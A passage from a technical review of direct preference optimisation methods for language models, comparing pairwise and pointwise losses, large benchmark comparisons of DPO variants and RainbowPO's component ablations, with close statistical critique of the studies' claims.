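The reward for a shared shift may also be small at the settings that worked best. Every log-ratio starts at zero, where APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO give equal weight to raising the chosen response and lowering the rejected one, as DPO does. For NCA with its best β of 0.0003, log-ratios of −100 and −300 would make the two weights differ by only about 9%. In the paper's first version, Gorbatovski and colleagues proved that the gradients of these losses point in the same direction as DPO's as β approaches zero, and suggested that performance should be similar at small β. The pointwise losses still trailed at 8B with very small β values, so either their log-ratios grew large during training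 or something other than prompt bias contributed to the gap.

ASFT's results partly fit the explanation. In the pair used earlier to compare the losses, the chosen response has an average log-probability of −1.20 per token and the rejected one −1.15. At β = 1, ASFT pushes the chosen response up with weight 0.70 and the rejected one down with weight 0.32. At β = 0.1, its best setting at 8B, the weights are 0.52 and 0.48, close to the equal weights of a pairwise loss. Tuning therefore made ASFT behave more like ORPO, and its win rate rose, but it still finished 7.43 points behind ORPO. Nearly equal weights at the start of training do not explain that remaining gap.

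Pointwise losses may have a benefit that win rates don't measure. Likelihood displacement lowers the log-ratios of both responses, and it did serious damage in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment. Cal-DPO's second term resists this shared drop. A loss that uses some capacity to prevent the drop could be better for safety training even if its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is lower.

### Tests on small networks and trained models

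To test the explanation in a controlled setting, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained very small neural networks on artificial preferences. Each of the 2,000 examples had a random number for the prompt and two numbers for the quality of its responses. They centred the two qualities on zero. In the biased version of the data, they then added 0.9 to both whenever the prompt's number was below 0.5. The better response was almost always chosen.

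The networks had one hidden layer of 1 to 8 units and produced a score from the prompt and a response's quality. β was 1 throughout, and each result is an average over 1,000 random seeds. DPO, SimPO and ORPO reduce to the same loss in this setting, so the pairwise group contained only that loss and IPO.

Without the added bias, all the losses ranked responses equally accurately at every network size. With it, the results depended on size:

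| Hidden units | Pairwise compared with pointwise accuracy | The researchers' counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overlapping results | Llama 3B in conversation |
| 3 | Pairwise clearly higher | Llama 8B in conversation |
| More than 4 | Nearly equal | Llama 3B on TL;DR |

The gap appeared in the data with prompt bias but not in the unbiased control data, which shows that the proposed mechanism can work. But the experiment's design makes the gap likely. To rank two responses correctly, a network only has to score the higher-quality one higher, whereas to remove the bias it has to learn a jump at 0.5.

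The last column is less convincing because the researchers matched network sizes to language models after seeing the Llama results. A small gap fits the theory whether the model has too little capacity or plenty, so almost any pattern could fit the curve. A measure of task difficulty chosen before training would make the theory easier to refute.

They also measured prompt bias in the networks and in the trained Llama models. Their measure is an intraclass correlation, which compares the variation between prompts with the total variation in scores:

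$$\text{ICC}_1 = 2\,\frac{\text{variance of the prompts' average scores}}{\text{variance of all scores}} - 1$$

If one prompt's pair is scored 3 and 2 and another's is scored −2 and −3, the two variances are 6.25 and 6.5, and the measure is 0.92. If training then moves both pairs to 0.5 and −0.5, the prompts have equal averages and the measure falls to −1.

Pointwise losses lowered this measure more than pairwise losses did on the biased artificial data. The 8B Llama models trained with pointwise losses also had lower values than those trained with pairwise losses, but the 3B results were mixed in both conversation and summarisation. The real models thus follow the predicted pattern at 8B, where the performance gap is largest. However, the formulas for pointwise losses almost directly imply that they reduce prompt bias, and the evidence doesn't show that this reduction made the 8B models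 worse at ranking.

### Testing the division into two groups

The final version of the paper uses a permutation test to assess the difference between the groups. Eight algorithms can be divided into a first and second group of four in 70 ways. The p-value is the share of those divisions in which the first group leads by at least as much as the pairwise losses did.

| Benchmark | Pairwise lead at 3B | p | Pairwise lead at 8B | p |
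|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, LC win rate | 0.49 | 0.057 | 5.13 | 0.014 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 1.51 | 0.014 | 7.36 | 0.014 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.40 | 0.014 | 4.85 | 0.014 |
| MT-Bench | 0.01 | 0.443 | 0.25 | 0.014 |

The repeated p-value of 0.014 is 1/70, the smallest possible with eight algorithms, four per group. It means that every pairwise loss ranked above every pointwise one, and it would be the same whether the groups were 0.1 or 10 points apart. The test is one-sided, and a two-sided version could not give a value below 0.029. Neither version could meet the 0.006 threshold that a Bonferroni correction for all eight tests would require. With five algorithms in each group, the smallest one-sided value would be 1/252, or 0.004.

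More benchmarks can't make up for the small number of algorithms. All four benchmarks at 8B test the same eight training methods, and the methods in a group aren't independent samples of possible losses. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all use log-ratios, ended up with the same learning rate and scored within 0.06 points of one another on the length-controlled measure. They could share a weakness unrelated to being pointwise.

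Each score comes from the best single run in a search, so it may partly reflect luck. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore also averaged each algorithm's top three configurations. At 8B, the pairwise averages on the length-controlled measure ranged from 25.7% to 27.1%, and the pointwise ones from 20.3% to 22.8%, so the gap between the groups doesn't depend on one lucky run per algorithm. ORPO fell from first among the pairwise losses to last, which shows that its rank depends on precise tuning. At 3B, the averages of the two groups overlap.

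The best way to address the concern about grouping is to change only the ranking rule. The researchers tested this with two further scores, training pairwise and pointwise versions of each on mathematics. One score came from AlphaPO, which reshapes SimPO's score with an extra parameter. The other came from f-DPO, which replaces the KL divergence in DPO's derivation with another divergence, here the forward KL.

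At 14B, the pairwise loss beat the pointwise loss by 2.4 points when both used AlphaPO's score (31.6% against 29.2%) and by 0.9 points when both used f-DPO's (28.4% against 27.5%). ORPO, which is pairwise, also beat ASFT, which is pointwise and uses the same score, by 2.0 points. Although there are only three of these comparisons, they are better evidence than the permutation test because each holds the score fixed.

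At 7B, the lead over f-DPO was 0.3 points, which is within the variation between seeds. Each model has results from four seeds, but even the base model, before any alignment training, has a standard deviation across seeds, so the seeds must at least partly control how answers are sampled. The reported variation may therefore not include differences between training runs.

KTO, the best-known pointwise algorithm, was not among the eight. APO-Zero is a partial substitute, because it matches KTO with a zero reference point. KTO's usual estimate of that point is the same for every prompt in a batch, so it can't correct for differences between prompts. If the prompt-bias explanation is right, KTO should have the same disadvantage on paired data.

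### How the claim changed between versions

Gorbatovski and colleagues presented an early version at an ICLR workshop in 2025. They had already identified the choice between pairwise and pointwise losses as the key factor, based on results from the two Llama models. Their explanation was simpler than in the later version. They suggested that larger models could better exploit a pairwise signal, and supported this with small networks of one or three hidden units, in which the pairwise advantage grew with size. They warned that the advantage might change in models above 8B parameters.

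By May 2025, the abstract called the choice between pairwise and pointwise losses "the primary determinant of alignment success" and attributed the gap to prompt bias. The ICML 2026 version keeps similar wording but limits the claim to offline training on fixed preference pairs and adds that the differences appear mainly at intermediate difficulty.

Under the first explanation, the pairwise advantage should keep growing with model size, while under the second it should shrink once a model has capacity to spare. On mathematics, the gap with f-DPO's score grew from 0.3 points at 7B to 0.9 at 14B. This is also consistent with the second explanation if 14B is still in the intermediate range, so distinguishing between the two would require models large enough that the task is easy for them.

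## Rankings across many algorithms, tasks and model sizes

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each of their eight algorithms separately. Two other comparisons were broader but tuned their algorithms less thoroughly. Spangher and colleagues at Google trained one model on two tasks with most of the well-known preference methods, including reinforcement learning. Li's OXRL study covered four model sizes and, at one of them, 19 variants of DPO. In both studies, the ranking of the algorithms changed between tests, though some of the reversals come from the settings or the scoring.

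### Google's comparison on two tasks

Spangher and colleagues used more than 3,500 training runs and 30,000 hours on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Every run started from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters that had already gone through SFT for its task, either Reddit TL;DR summaries or HH dialogues. A 2-billion-parameter reward model supplied the training signal. In a third set of runs, on summaries only, it was replaced by a formula that combined a length penalty with ROUGE, a measure of overlap with a reference text.

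Each algorithm had a search grid of 27 settings, combining three learning rates, three KL penalty weights and three values of one algorithm-specific parameter. The researchers filtered the runs by reward and ROUGE, then had a judge compare the selected models with the SFT model on 200 prompts. *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, an earlier workshop version, covered 16 algorithms. The 2025 paper reports 17, but its results table has 18 rows. With 18 algorithms and three sets of runs, the grid accounts for 1,458 runs. If the remaining runs repeated some settings with new seeds, the published win rates don't show how much the scores varied.

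The table shows percentage win rates over the SFT model for the direct alignment algorithms and four other methods. DRO (direct reward optimisation) learns from a numerical score for each response, and EXO (exact preference optimisation) is another relative of DPO. Best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several samples. REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method in reinforcement learning, and subtracting a baseline, the expected reward, from the reward makes it less noisy.

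| Algorithm | TL;DR, 2B judge | HH, 2B judge | TL;DR, 7B judge | HH, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62 | 67 | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 66 | 48 | 69 | 51 |
| GPO | 61 | 46 | 64 | 49 |
| DRO | 58 | 52 | 61 | 58 |
| KTO | 52 | 56 | 57 | 59 |
| SLiC | 48 | 49 | 48 | 52 |
| EXO | 48 | 43 | 51 | 48 |
| Best-of-N cloning | 64 | 52 | 68 | 58 |
| GRPO | 65 | 63 | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66 | 64 | 69 | 69 |
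| PPO | 54 | 57 | 58 | 59 |

With 200 prompts, a win rate has to reach about 57% to differ significantly from 50%, and two algorithms have to be about 10 points apart for the difference between them to be significant. On TL;DR, the 2B judge's scores for IPO, GRPO, DPO, GPO and DRO are within 8 points of each other, which is too close to rank them. DPO's 10-point lead over KTO is just significant, and its 14-point lead over SLiC is clearer. On HH, DPO leads IPO by 19 points, or 3.9 standard errors. Its leads over SLiC (18 points) and KTO (11) are also significant, but its lead over GRPO (4) is not.

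These are only a few of many possible comparisons. After a Bonferroni correction for comparing DPO with its six direct rivals on both tasks, its lead on HH remains significant over all of them except KTO. None of its leads on TL;DR remains significant, though those over SLiC and EXO narrowly miss the threshold.

A similar correction for all 36 comparisons with the SFT model raises the threshold to about 61%. Only DPO, GRPO and REINFORCE with a baseline pass it on both tasks. All three used responses that the model wrote during training, including DPO, since Spangher and colleagues used an online version of it. PPO also used such responses but did much worse, so they weren't sufficient by themselves.

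The abstract lists IPO and best-of-N cloning among the consistently top-performing algorithms. Both did well on TL;DR, but neither was significantly better than the SFT model on HH with the 2B judge.

### How far to trust the two judges

The 2B judge appears to be the reward model that guided the training, or one very like it, so a trained model might have learned to exploit its errors. If so, its scores should fall with a different judge. But all 36 scores were the same or higher with the 7B judge, and the average rose by about 4 points. This is reassuring, though both judges are Gemma models and may share biases.

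Spangher and colleagues estimate that the 7B judge is 70% accurate. If its errors were symmetric, expected win rates could not exceed 70%, but GRPO scored 75% on TL;DR. That is only 1.5 standard errors above the limit, so it could be due to chance, but under the same assumption DPO's 69% would imply a true win rate of 97.5%. More plausibly, the judge is more accurate when two responses differ a lot, or it favours some feature that training made more common.

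The sample outputs make the second possibility hard to dismiss. Some of the summaries the researchers present as good run sentences together without spaces and use abbreviations such as "idk". Their bad examples include one summary that consists of the letter A and another that repeats a word fragment until it ends. They warn that such collapsed outputs sometimes earned artificially high rewards.

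### Why IPO fell behind on dialogue

IPO tied for first place on TL;DR and came thirteenth of 18 on HH. Across all 18 algorithms, the rank correlation between the two tasks is 0.65 with the 2B judge. Among the seven direct alignment algorithms it is only 0.23.

The shape of the loss curve probably doesn't explain IPO's fall. The scores for GPO, the family that contains both DPO and IPO, are 61% and 46%, which resemble IPO's more than DPO's. Tang and colleagues found that different curves gave similar results once each had its own β, so the 21-point gap between DPO and GPO probably has another cause.

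One possible explanation is the source of the data. The paper describes DPO as online but doesn't describe IPO or GPO that way, and in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, fresh responses raised DPO's conversation score by 30 points. Another possible explanation is the selected settings. On HH, IPO's learning rate was 10⁻⁶, ten times DPO's. The first filter used reward and ROUGE, so it may have kept a model that exploited the reward model over one that wrote better dialogue.

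The published settings don't resolve this, because the meaning of β is unclear. DPO was tuned over β values of 0, 0.1 and 0.5, and 0 was best on TL;DR. In the standard DPO loss, β = 0 makes the loss $\log 2$ for every pair, so the model would learn nothing. IPO's best value on HH was also 0, which would make its usual target, $\frac{1}{2\beta}$, infinite. The paper calls β a regularisation weight, so in this code it may multiply a separate penalty. A reader can't use these values in another library without knowing the formula.

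The learning rates have a similar problem. Many of the selected runs used 10⁻⁷, the lowest value in the stated grid, so even lower rates might have done better. Others used 5 × 10⁻⁷, which isn't in the grid. The list of best settings has no entry for KTO or SLiC, the two familiar algorithms that did worst on TL;DR.

### Li's comparison at four model sizes

Li used eight algorithms to train instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K. Five were offline: SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO. The other three were online relatives of GRPO, including SGRPO, which computes its updates token by token, and GSPO, which treats each response as a whole.

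The offline preference methods used synthetic pairs. All eight algorithms used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and the four offline preference losses used a β of 0.1. Li updated all the weights of the smaller models but used LoRA at 7B. The study, including the experiment on DPO variants, took about 235 GPU-hours and cost about $705, so other laboratories could afford to repeat it.

The table shows GSM8K accuracy in per cent, first with strict extraction (the number after the answer marker) and then with flexible extraction (the last number in the response). The strict scores of the untrained 1.5B and 7B models are derived from the gains Li reports.

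| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 / – | 10.7 / 62.9 | 76 / – |
| SFT | 54.7 / 55.6 | 18.0 / 44.3 | 76.4 / 80.3 |
| DPO | 51.2 / 49.8 | 16.5 / 42.9 | 83.9 / 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 / 52.3 | – | 81.4 / 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 / 51.2 | – | 80.2 / 82.5 |
| SimPO | 43.4 / 43.1 | 6.9 / 40.6 | 85.8 / 81.0 |

These are the original runs, from before Li corrected the seed fault. In the corrected runs at 1.5B, SimPO averaged 38.7%. SGRPO scored 58.0% at that size, the best result of the eight.

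Li found that with strict extraction, SimPO was the worst of the five offline algorithms at 1.5B parameters and the best at 7B. With flexible extraction, it was last at 1.5B and 3B and fourth at 7B, 4 points behind DPO.

At 7B, SimPO's strict score is 4.85 points higher than its flexible score. An answer can pass the strict test and fail the flexible one only if another number follows the correct one, so this happened on at least 64 of the 1,319 problems. Li interprets the higher strict score as unusually good formatting, but the model apparently often kept writing after it had answered, which a user would regard as a fault.

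The strict score may still be the fairer measure of SimPO's arithmetic, because the extra text doesn't make the marked answer wrong. The better of the two scores is 85.8% for SimPO and 85.0% for DPO. That gap and SimPO's 2.0-point lead on the strict score are both well within sampling error. The evidence therefore supports a smaller claim than Li's, that SimPO was far behind DPO at 1.5B and about level with it at 7B, where each had one effective training run.

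Model size may not be the reason it caught up. Li switched to LoRA at 7B and lists no 7B run that updated all the weights, so size and training method changed together. Li reports that a factorial experiment rules out LoRA as the cause, but the budget lists only three LoRA runs and three full fine-tuning runs at 3B, where the strict scores are especially hard to interpret.

The untrained 3B model solved 62.9% of the problems by flexible extraction but only 10.7% by strict extraction, so it usually left out the marker or misused it. SFT raised the strict score to 18.0% but lowered the flexible score to 44.3%, so it appears either to help or to do serious harm, depending on the extraction rule. All three trained 3B models also had lower strict scores than any trained 1.5B model. At 3B, the strict ranking mainly reflects how reliably the models used the marker.

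### SimPO with a β of 0.1

SimPO's settings are a likely cause of its poor results at 1.5B. Li used γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, while Meng and colleagues selected β values of 2 to 10.

The gradient shows the effect. Let $d = a_w - a_l$ be the chosen response's lead in average log-probability per token. SimPO weights each pair by

$$s = \sigma(\gamma - \beta d)$$

and then multiplies the whole gradient by β. A useful loss gives less weight to pairs that the model already orders correctly. The table compares a pair whose chosen response leads by 1 with a pair whose chosen response trails by 1. A lead of 1 makes its typical token 2.7 times as probable as the rejected response's.

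| Settings | Target lead, γ/β | Weight when leading by 1 | Weight when trailing by 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li: β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.1 |
| Meng and colleagues, Llama-3 SFT model: β = 2.0, γ = 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 3.5 |
| Meng and colleagues, Llama-3 chat model: β = 2.5, γ = 1.4 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 3.9 |
| Meng and colleagues, the same model with better labels: β = 10, γ = 3 | 0.3 | 0.0009 | 1.00 | 1,100 |

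With Li's settings, the badly ordered pair gets only 8% more weight than the well-ordered one. The loss is almost a straight line, so training keeps pushing the two responses apart with nearly constant force. At the target lead of 5, the typical token in the chosen response would be 148 times as probable as the typical token in the rejected one. If the chosen tokens had a typical probability of 80%, the rejected ones would have to fall to about 0.5%.

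The small β doesn't make the updates correspondingly small, because Li's optimiser, a version of Adam, largely cancels the overall scale of the gradient. Constant pressure against rejected solutions could be especially harmful in mathematics, where a wrong solution often contains many correct steps. LoRA may have limited this damage at 7B by restricting how the model could change. A run at 1.5B with β = 2 would show how much of SimPO's deficit comes from the small β.

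Even with a suitable β, SimPO might not have been ahead. In their own experiments, Meng and colleagues tuned SimPO for conversation, and it scored 5 to 7 points below DPO on GSM8K in two of the four main set-ups and less than 1 point above it in the other two.

### Nineteen variants against DPO

In a second experiment, Li trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds for each. Li counts DPO as a variant, making 20 in total. The table shows GSM8K results for 13 of the 20. DPOP penalises a fall in the chosen response's probability, and SPPO (self-play preference optimisation) comes from work on iterative training.

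| Algorithm | Average | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6 | 1.5 | +2.8 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2 | 1.6 | +2.4 | 0.093 |
| CPO | 51.4 | 1.6 | +1.7 | 0.22 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| Hinge | 49.9 | 2.4 | +0.1 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – | – |
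| R-DPO | 46.8 | 2.5 | −3.0 | 0.084 |
| β-DPO | 45.8 | 4.3 | −4.0 | 0.11 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | Below 0.0001 |

At the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.0026, SimPO is the only variant that differs significantly from DPO. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use DPO and that better loss functions bring negligible gains.

The experiment was very unlikely to identify a winner. Each algorithm was run five times. If the others vary as much as DPO, whose standard deviation was 2.27 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 1.4 points. With so few runs, the corrected threshold is about 4.3 standard errors, so a variant would need to lead by about 6 points. ORPO led by 4.1 points, which is also less than the 4.3 points required by a normal approximation that ignores the small number of runs.

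Li claims 80% power to detect differences as small as 1 point. For a true difference of that size, the power is about 10% without the correction and 1% with it. A variant would need a true advantage of roughly 8 points for the corrected test to have 80% power.

Testing the algorithms together, rather than in 19 separate comparisons, shows that they differ on GSM8K at these settings, although the data can't establish which ones beat DPO. If the 19 algorithms other than SimPO, including DPO, had equal true averages, seed noise alone would give their five-run averages a variance of about 1.4. The actual variance is 9.3, almost seven times as large. Subtracting the noise leaves a standard deviation of about 2.8 points between the algorithms' true averages, or 2.2 points without AlphaPO.

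IPO's result, for example, is not statistically significant in the table, but in the corrected three-seed runs IPO beat DPO by 3.2 points on average, and its worst run (52.0%) was above DPO's best (49.6%).

The variance comparison relies on the reported variation between seeds. That variation is doubtful because 12 of the 20 algorithms ended with identical losses for every seed, so both the comparison and Li's p-values could be wrong in either direction.

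Li also describes three variants as having trained pathologically. SPPO's loss reached 84, β-DPO was very unstable, and Cal-DPO finished with a loss between 10 and 45. Li may have misread the loss for Cal-DPO, which ranked fifth. With β = 0.1, its usual formula starts at $25 + 25 + \log 2$, or about 50.7, because neither log-ratio has yet moved towards its target. If Li used that formula, a final loss of 10 to 45 would mean that training was working.

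Li found that no kind of modification reliably did better, citing the losses without a reference policy, which ranged from first place to last. But of these losses, ORPO (first) and CPO (sixth) include an imitation term, while AlphaPO and SimPO (the bottom two) don't. DPOP, in second place, also protects the probability of the chosen response. In the corrected runs, SFT alone scored 54.4%, higher than every variant, so losses that resemble imitation had an advantage on this task. AlphaPO generalises SimPO and may also have used an unsuitable β.

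Some of the categories are also doubtful. Li lists ODPO under data augmentation and R-DPO under alternative divergences, but neither method changes the data or the divergence. ODPO adds an offset to the margin and R-DPO regularises length, according to both the usual definitions and the project page for oxRL, the framework used in the experiments.

Li writes that each variant ran at its published default settings. SimPO probably did not, because its average of 38.2% is close to the 38.7% in the main experiment, where β was 0.1. Even true defaults would favour algorithms whose inventors had worked on similar models and tasks.

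### Other tests and other models

The same 1.5B models score almost the same on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The five algorithms Li tested range from 26.50% to 27.04% on MATH, whereas SGRPO and SimPO differ by 19.3 points on GSM8K.

| Algorithm | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| SGRPO | 58.0 | 26.58 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 27.04 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 26.64 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 26.50 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 26.72 |

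Li describes this as an inversion of the ranking, with SimPO rising from last place to second. The scores correspond to between 1,325 and 1,352 correct answers on MATH's 5,000 test problems. That 27-problem range is smaller than one standard error of the difference between two scores, so the MATH results don't establish a ranking to compare with the one for GSM8K.

All the models trained on GSM8K, and the range may be narrow because that training did not carry over to harder mathematics. The narrow range therefore does not show that the choice of algorithm is unimportant for harder problems. Li's general tests are consistent with this explanation. On three benchmarks of science questions and common sense, the trained 1.5B models averaged 59.0% to 59.5%, against 59.3% for the untrained model. Comparing the algorithms on MATH would require training models on similar problems.

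Meng and colleagues applied the same nine algorithms, with separate tuning, in each of four set-ups, so their results show whether rankings carry over between models on the same test. The table gives rank correlations between three of the set-ups. It leaves out the Llama-3 SFT model because two tables in the paper assign some of its scores to different algorithms.

| Set-ups compared | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K |
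|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT and Mistral chat | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Mistral SFT and Llama-3 chat | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Mistral chat and Llama-3 chat | 0.66 | 0.12 |

The conversation rankings were fairly consistent across set-ups, with SimPO, R-DPO and DPO in the top three places each time. The GSM8K rankings showed little consistency. ORPO ranked first on the Mistral SFT model but eighth of nine on the Mistral chat model. The researchers trained on UltraFeedback prompts and tuned for conversation, so GSM8K accuracy was a side effect. Rankings may therefore be more stable on the kind of task the training targets, though three set-ups from one laboratory are weak evidence.

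### Is the loss function worth one point?

Li summarises the study as a hierarchy in which model size is worth about 50 points on GSM8K, the training paradigm about 10, the choice between online and offline training about 9, and the loss function about 1, although these figures don't measure the same kind of difference.

The 50-point gain attributed to size matches DPO's rise from 34.0% at 0.5B to 83.9% at 7B. But the untrained models already differed by about 56 points, so the gain comes from choosing a better starting model. DPO's scores also didn't rise steadily with size, as its strict score fell by almost 35 points between 1.5B and 3B.

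The 9-point advantage for online training is the gap between SGRPO, the best online method, and DPO at 1.5B parameters. SGRPO beat SFT by only 3.6 points. The other two online methods, GSPO and CISPO, scored much lower, at 39.6% and 5.2%. At 0.5B, SGRPO scored slightly below DPO and cost 46 times as much as the best offline methods.

By the same measure, the best variant's lead over DPO, changing the loss function adds 4.1 points. The median absolute difference between a variant and DPO is 2.4 points, although noise inflates both figures. SimPO scores 11.5 points below DPO, so an unsuitable combination of loss and settings can lower the score by more than any alternative raised it. The estimate of 1 point is too low for this experiment, which covers only one task at one model size.

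Li's broader advice can still be right. A developer who can choose a much better starting model will usually gain more from it than from replacing DPO with a variant. Ivison and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about preference data. But a developer who has already settled on a model and data has only smaller choices left, and a gain of 2 or 3 points may be worthwhile.

### The comparison with GANs

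Li compares the results with earlier research on generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator, which produces images, against a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. Researchers proposed many new loss functions for GANs, often with experiments in which the new loss performed best.

*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven of these losses with the same network architecture on four image datasets. The researchers tuned each loss on each dataset by random hyperparameter search, and studied how the results varied with search size and random seed. Repeating the experiments would take about 6.85 years on a single GPU. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images after an image classifier has processed them.

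Most of the losses could reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts. The researchers found no evidence that any of them consistently beat the non-saturating loss from the original GAN paper. They suggested that reported improvements could come more from larger computing budgets and more tuning than from fundamental changes to the algorithm. They also argued that papers should summarise the distribution of results, because training is unstable and the best score alone can mislead.

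Direct alignment is similar in that researchers produced many losses faster than anyone compared them, but Li's experiment isn't a close counterpart to Lucic and colleagues'. They tuned every loss and found similar scores, whereas Li ran each variant at one setting and found a 15.7-point range. Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiment is closer in design because they tuned every algorithm. They found little difference among the pairwise losses but a consistent gap between pairwise and pointwise losses at 8B, so tuning did not make all the alternatives equivalent.

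Later GAN research also compared more than losses. *StudioGAN* (2022) provides a common library of seven architectures, four adversarial losses and 12 regularisation modules that researchers can combine and test under shared conditions. Its comparisons of whole systems showed, for example, that StyleGAN2 tended to produce more diverse but lower-quality images than BigGAN. Such benchmarks can detect a useful combination of changes even when changing the loss alone makes little difference.

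### Where the two studies agree

Neither study found an offline variant significantly better than DPO. Spangher and colleagues compared the variants with an online version of DPO, which probably had an advantage. Li compared them with ordinary offline DPO but had too few runs to detect a moderate improvement.

Versions of GRPO also ranked at or near the top in both studies, at 2B parameters in Google's experiments and 1.5B in Li's. Li's results with GSPO and CISPO show that a high ranking depends heavily on the details of the online algorithm. KTO never led in either study, but neither study used its ability to learn from unpaired responses.

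The two studies' results for IPO differ. IPO matched DPO on Google's summaries, was far behind it on dialogue, and was probably ahead on Li's mathematics problems. The studies used different tasks, loss implementations and data sources, so we can't tell which of these caused the difference.

The closest thing to a later replication is a small check in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026), a paper on models that imitate individual users' writing. The researchers compared DPO with IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO on two tasks that involved writing Amazon reviews. None of the four consistently beat DPO, and in several cases they did noticeably worse on ROUGE-L and METEOR, which measure similarity to a reference text. The researchers call these experiments preliminary and used them to justify keeping DPO for the rest of their work. For CPO, the paper cites constrained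 policy optimisation, a 2017 reinforcement learning method, so it's unclear whether the experiment tested the DPO variant with the same abbreviation.

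## Which modifications of DPO help

Zhao and colleagues added and removed components of DPO one at a time. Their experiments, along with smaller tests by developers of open models, are the most direct evidence on what each change contributes. Comparisons of whole algorithms can't show which of their parts matter. SimPO, for example, changes three parts of DPO at once.

### Where RainbowPO's gain comes from

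Every run started from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model generated five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, the reward model ArmoRM scored them, and the best and worst formed a preference pair. Most runs lasted three epochs. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B then judged the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.

RainbowPO, the combined method, uses length normalisation, a mixed reference policy and contextual scaling. It raised the length-controlled (LC) win rate from 22.92% to 51.66%. The table shows the intermediate scores. Warm-up is the initial period of training, when the learning rate rises to its full value.

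| Model | GPT-4, LC | GPT-4, raw | Llama, LC | Llama, raw | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.88 | 42.29 | 57.78 | 57.96 | 2,169 |
| DPO with new warm-up | 43.65 | 43.94 | 60.13 | 58.20 | 2,284 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 44.27 | 42.37 | 61.37 | 58.94 | 1,942 |
| The same with mixed reference | 47.45 | 45.89 | 61.91 | 58.07 | 1,890 |
| The same with new warm-up | 48.52 | 45.88 | 63.37 | 59.95 | 1,919 |
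| The same with contextual scaling (RainbowPO) | 51.66 | 47.92 | 63.94 | 59.69 | 1,878 |
| SimPO with new warm-up | 48.40 | 44.57 | 60.90 | 56.46 | 1,843 |

Plain DPO on the same data gained 19 points, two-thirds of RainbowPO's 28.7-point gain. With the new warm-up, DPO achieved 72% of that gain, and SimPO achieved 89%. RainbowPO leads the better DPO run by 8.0 points on the headline measure, well beyond sampling error, but by 4.0 points on GPT-4's raw win rate, just short of significance.

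The two DPO runs also give a rough idea of the noise. Their listed settings differ only in the warm-up, which was 10% of training in the first run and 150 updates in the second. If both runs used the common batch size of 128, 10% of training was about 140 updates, so the results should have been almost identical. Yet the four win rates were 1.5 points higher on average in the second run. Many of the effects that Zhao and colleagues report for single components are smaller. The next table gives the average change over the same four win rates.

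| Component | Added to DPO | Added to length-normalised DPO | Removed from RainbowPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | +1.8 | – | −4.9 |
| Mixed reference policy | 0.0 | +1.6 | 0.0 |
| Contextual scaling | +0.2 | +0.4 | −1.4 |
| Square link function (IPO) | −1.7 | – | – |
| Target margin | −0.7 | −0.5 | – |
| Rejection sampling | +0.1 | −0.9 | – |
| SFT loss | – | −2.3 | – |

The paper prints −1.21 for the square link function, but the four changes it lists average −1.71.

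RainbowPO had an advantage because it was tuned last. Zhao and colleagues searched greedily, keeping the best settings found for one component before adding the next, and they used AlpacaEval 2 both to choose settings and to report the final results. Part of the measured gain from each choice can therefore be luck, and these lucky gains can accumulate when a method is assembled in several steps.

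RainbowPO's lead over SimPO also depends on the length of training. After one epoch, RainbowPO scored 48.08% and SimPO 47.96%. Two more epochs added 3.6 points to RainbowPO's score and 0.4 to SimPO's, but a fourth lowered RainbowPO's to 50.61%. SimPO might also have scored higher with other settings. Its listed target margin is 0.1, whereas Meng and colleagues used 3 with the same β of 10. In their experiment with the same starting model and a similar dataset, SimPO reached 53.7%. The gap between SimPO's scores in the two studies is larger than RainbowPO's lead over SimPO.

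### Length normalisation

Length normalisation has the best record of the seven components, but its benefit comes partly from shorter answers. Adding it to DPO raised the length-controlled win rate, as judged by GPT-4, by 2.4 points and the raw win rate by only 0.1, while the average answer became 10% shorter. This is an improvement for readers who regard extra length as padding, but not for those who only want to know which answer the judge preferred.

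Zhao and colleagues write that they searched only β when adding length normalisation and held the learning rate fixed, but they list a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ for plain DPO and 10⁻⁶ for every length-normalised run. Some of the gain may come from the higher rate.

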